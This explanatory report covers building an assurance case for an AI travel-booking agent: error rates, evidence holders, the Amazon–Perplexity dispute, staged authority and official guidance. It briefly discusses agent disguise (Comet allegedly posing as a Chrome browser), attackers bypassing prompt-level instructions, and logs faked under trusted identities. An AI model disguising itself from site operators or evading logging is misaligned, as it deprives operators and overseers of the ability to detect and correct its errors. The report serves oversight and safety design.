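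To test whether users notice errors, the developer could give volunteers itineraries that include 50 with planted mistakes. If they catch 45 before the cancellation deadline, the detection rate is 90%, with an interval of about 79% to 96%. If every failed trip is a wrong booking, about 0.8% of trips would contain an error that nobody catches in time, or a little over 2% at the pessimistic ends of both intervals. Volunteers who know they are in a trial may read more carefully than a traveller in a hurry, so the real rate of uncaught errors could be higher.

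### Claims without adequate support

Some claims that users care about have no adequate support, and the developer should mark them as such in the case:

- Private information reaches only the right people. The list of colleagues limits who receives emails, but not what the agent writes to them or types into the airline's forms. OpenAI points out that nobody can always undo a disclosure.
- Severe failures occur in fewer than one in 10,000 trips. By the 3/n bound, 400 trips without one would support only an upper limit of 0.75%.
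- The agent resists attack methods that testers don't yet know about.
- The agent uses good judgement on unfamiliar requests. Testers can judge only the cases they think of, and people may disagree about the right choice.

The last of these can return as a hidden assumption. If the case relies on the agent to ask for help with unusual requests, it also relies on the agent's judgement about what is unusual. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that designers or operators, never the agent, decide when an action needs human approval. A fixed rule such as "ask before joining any membership scheme" follows that advice but covers only situations that someone foresaw.

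### Who holds the evidence

The trip agent's developer can't assemble the whole case alone. Other organisations hold part of the evidence, and any of them can change something the argument depends on.

| Party | Evidence it holds | Possible change without notice | Effect on the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Attack results, version history | Replaces the model | The completion rate no longer applies |
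| Agent developer | Harness code, tests, run logs | Adds a tool or rewrites instructions | Any claim may need new evidence |
| Browser maker | How profiles and permissions work | Starts offering saved cards from another profile | The spending cap may fail |
| Website operator | Booking records, page code, refund terms | Redesigns the site or shortens the refund period | Bookings may fail or become irreversible |
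| Card issuer | Accepted and declined payments | Allows a negative balance | The spending cap fails |
| User | The trip's purpose, approvals, accounts in the profile | Saves a personal card on the airline's site | The spending cap fails |

OpenAI advises companies to find out what evidence a provider can supply about the controls it operates, and suggests asking vendors for threat models and past security audits. A company with a large contract may get them, but a traveller using a consumer product probably won't. Reid and colleagues identify who can act on each risk they examine, and describe some risks that no existing organisation can handle.

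Changes could easily outpace full retesting. Suppose the model changes six times a year, the harness 26 times, the browser 13 times and each of the two sites 12 times. That is 69 changes a year, or about one every five days. Simular's agent cost $15.70 per task on long computer tasks. At that rate, a full retest of 400 trips would cost $6,280, and repeating it after every change would cost about $430,000 a year.

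A cheaper approach is to run a small set of trips on the live sites every day, stopping before payment. Suppose the developer runs 20 and investigates if 14 or fewer succeed. With a true success rate of 92%, this would raise a false alarm about once in nine months. If a redesign cut the rate to 60%, the first day's runs would have an 87% chance of raising the alarm. But if the rate fell only to 85%, the daily chance would be about 7% and the alarm would take about two weeks on average, so detecting a gradual decline quickly requires a larger sample.

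The links in the case show which claims need new evidence after a change. If the model changes, the completion rate has to be measured again. The card's limit is unaffected, and the scripted payment test remains valid if the harness hasn't changed, because that test didn't use the model. This is a good reason to base the most serious claims on few parties and on parts that seldom change.

### Amazon and Perplexity

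The case also assumes that the airline and hotel let the agent use their sites. Amazon has gone to court over such access by Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, which can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that Amazon sued in November 2025, accusing Perplexity of covertly accessing customers' accounts. Perplexity called the lawsuit an attempt to block users from tools that don't see Amazon's advertising. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, Amazon also says Perplexity broke an earlier agreement to pause agentic shopping and disguised its agent as an ordinary Chrome browser.

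In March 2026 a federal judge temporarily barred Perplexity's agent, Comet, from Amazon, finding strong evidence that it broke a computer-fraud law. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned that order on 4 August. It reasoned that Comet acts on Amazon only when a user directs it to, so the users, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers. The Indian Express describes the decision as the first by a federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms.

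MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the court rejected a further bid by Amazon and left the August ruling in place. As of that date, no injunction kept Comet off Amazon. The lawsuit had not ended, because the August ruling concerned only the temporary ban, and Engadget notes that Amazon can still argue its case in the original court.

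The ruling gives agent developers some reassurance that a website can't easily use this law to exclude an agent its users have chosen. But it doesn't require Amazon to keep its pages stable, announce changes or share its records, and the court did not decide who pays when an agent orders the wrong item. A developer should list each site's tolerance of agents as an assumption in the assurance case and plan for losing access at short notice.

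Disguising the agent would weaken the assurance case even if it kept the agent on the site, because the operator couldn't tell the agent's mistakes from the user's or report them to the developer. But an operator that can recognise agents can also block them, so a developer has a commercial reason to disguise its agent.

### Widening the envelope in stages

The agent should start with a narrow scope and receive more authority only as evidence accumulates. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend phased deployment, with continuous evaluation to decide when to widen or roll back an agent's scope. In separate advice on cyber defence, reported in GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*, the directorate says autonomy should increase only as confidence and assurance measures mature.

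This advice leaves the thresholds to the organisation. The trip agent's developer might set these before the first stage begins:

| Stage | New authority | Evidence needed first | When to withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search and propose trips; the user books | Tests on simulated sites | The agent sends or buys anything |
| 2 | Book refundable trips after one approval | 400 sampled trips, with a lower bound of at least 85% on success; no breach in payment tests | Any unapproved payment, or a failed daily check |
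| 3 | Email four colleagues after an hour's delay | 300 draft emails without a serious disclosure | Any private information sent to the wrong person |
| 4 | Use a second airline | Tests of the new site and its links to existing services | A failed check on that site |

The number 300 in the third stage supports only an upper limit of about 1% on the rate of serious disclosures. That limit may be acceptable when the agent can write only to four colleagues and its emails are held before they are sent, but it would be poor support for letting the agent write to anyone.

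Adding an airline as a fifth service creates eight new routes along which the agent can carry data, one in each direction between the airline and each of the four existing services, and the developer has to test them all. In its guide, OpenAI recommends that, before expanding an agent's reach, developers document credible failures and abuses, what can influence the agent's decisions, and which sensitive actions need approval. It also recommends running response drills before granting broad autonomy, including one in which an agent tries to transfer sensitive data.

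The developer also needs to plan for withdrawing the agent's access to a service. If the developer disables access to an airline's site after the agent has bought an outbound flight, the user still needs a return flight. The harness could block new trips on that site and hand unfinished ones to the user, with a list of what the agent has booked, what remains to be booked and the cancellation deadline for each booking.

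After a model update, the developer should return the new version to the proposal stage and run it on the same 400 cases as the old one. The old version can keep serving users if the model developer still offers it. The Five Eyes agencies recommend keeping a way to revert to known good versions, but the developer can revert only the parts it controls and cannot restore last month's version of the airline's booking page.

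The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives a working example of graduated authority. Dayos, an automation company, replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent. Dayos scored each type of ticket by how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of tickets without an engineer, including password resets and access requests, and a reviewer audits a selection of these every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and production deployments.

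Dayos treats everything in the first group as fully reversible. This is doubtful for access requests, because someone wrongly given access can copy files before the next audit, and revoking access won't recover them. The example is useful for its method, but it includes cost savings and no error rates, so it isn't evidence that the boundaries are in the right places.

### Evidence from deployment

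Live use shows what people ask for, how often they reject a plan and how long they take to correct mistakes. A developer who also records the requests the agent declined can see which class of trips users want next.

Approval records need careful interpretation because, when users reject almost no plans, the agent may be right or the users may have stopped reading. IMDA recommends monitoring how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond, to detect people trusting it too readily. A typical response time of two seconds for a request that takes 15 seconds to read would suggest that users have stopped reading.

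Deployment data can't reveal failures that nobody notices, and a clean record at one stage is weak evidence of safety at the next. While the agent could only propose actions, it had no way to make a wrong payment, so thousands of successful proposals don't test what happens when it can pay. A quiet year with a few hundred users is also little evidence of how often the agent will be attacked once it has a million, because criminals will then have more reason to target it.

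Logs can also expose private information about the people they are meant to protect. A reviewer may have to read the user's email to confirm that the trip agent gave the right information to the right colleagues. OpenAI recommends keeping references and records of decisions while minimising private content. Such a log can prove that the agent sent an approved message, but perhaps not that the message was accurate. The developer could ask a small group of users to consent to fuller review, although those who agree may differ from those who don't.

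### What official guidance asks for

The Five Eyes guidance dates from May 2026. Singapore launched its framework in January and revised it in May and June after feedback from more than 60 companies. The two documents share much of their method but differ on how much an organisation should delegate.

| | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | IMDA |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable tasks | Low-risk and non-sensitive tasks only | A judgement based on likelihood and severity of harm; fixed workflows suit some tasks better |
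| Human approval | Before high-impact actions | At significant points, such as irreversible actions, with regular checks that oversight still works |
| Testing | Threat-based scenarios, red teaming and varied levels of autonomy | Overall accuracy, policy adherence and tool use before release |
| After release | Continuous evaluation, with rollback | Gradual rollout, with continuous monitoring |

The trip agent reads private email and spends money, so an organisation that strictly followed the Five Eyes guidance would not deploy it. The agencies say that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". That fits their caution, but it fits less well with their recommendation that several agents and a person approve high-stakes actions. Such approval would be unnecessary if organisations gave agents only low-risk tasks. Agreement between agents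 is also weak evidence if they share a model, because they would make the same mistakes.

Under Singapore's framework, the organisation would make the decision, but IMDA's case study on OpenClaw advises against deploying that agent in its default form in systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions. IMDA recommends several agents with narrow roles instead of one with unrestricted access. It also prefers approval rules enforced by the system to instructions in the prompt, which an agent may forget or an attacker may bypass. Before release, testers should attempt forbidden actions to confirm that the restrictions work. The trip agent's spending cap and payment tests fit this advice well.

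The US standards agency NIST has an AI Agent Standards Initiative with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI lists this initiative alongside NIST's zero-trust architecture, under which systems verify each request instead of trusting anything already inside the network. OpenAI says many such frameworks are still being extended to agents. The Five Eyes agencies also cite the zero-trust architecture and describe the relevant standards as immature. These sources help a developer choose controls, but they don't set a threshold that a trip agent must meet.

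The Five Eyes document is guidance, and compliance with Singapore's framework is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. Neither creates a binding audit rule. Organisations in Singapore are still legally accountable for what their agents do, and a company that has to keep auditable payment records must also keep them for payments made by an agent.

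An auditor would need to connect each payment to the person who requested the work, the agent that acted, the approval and the result. The Five Eyes agencies warn that actions taken under a trusted identity can produce logs that look legitimate even after an attacker has taken control. They recommend denying agents write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete records. Protecting the logs matters especially for the trip agent, which uses the traveller's own login. The airline's records may show only that the traveller bought a ticket, leaving the harness's log as the main evidence of who chose the flight.
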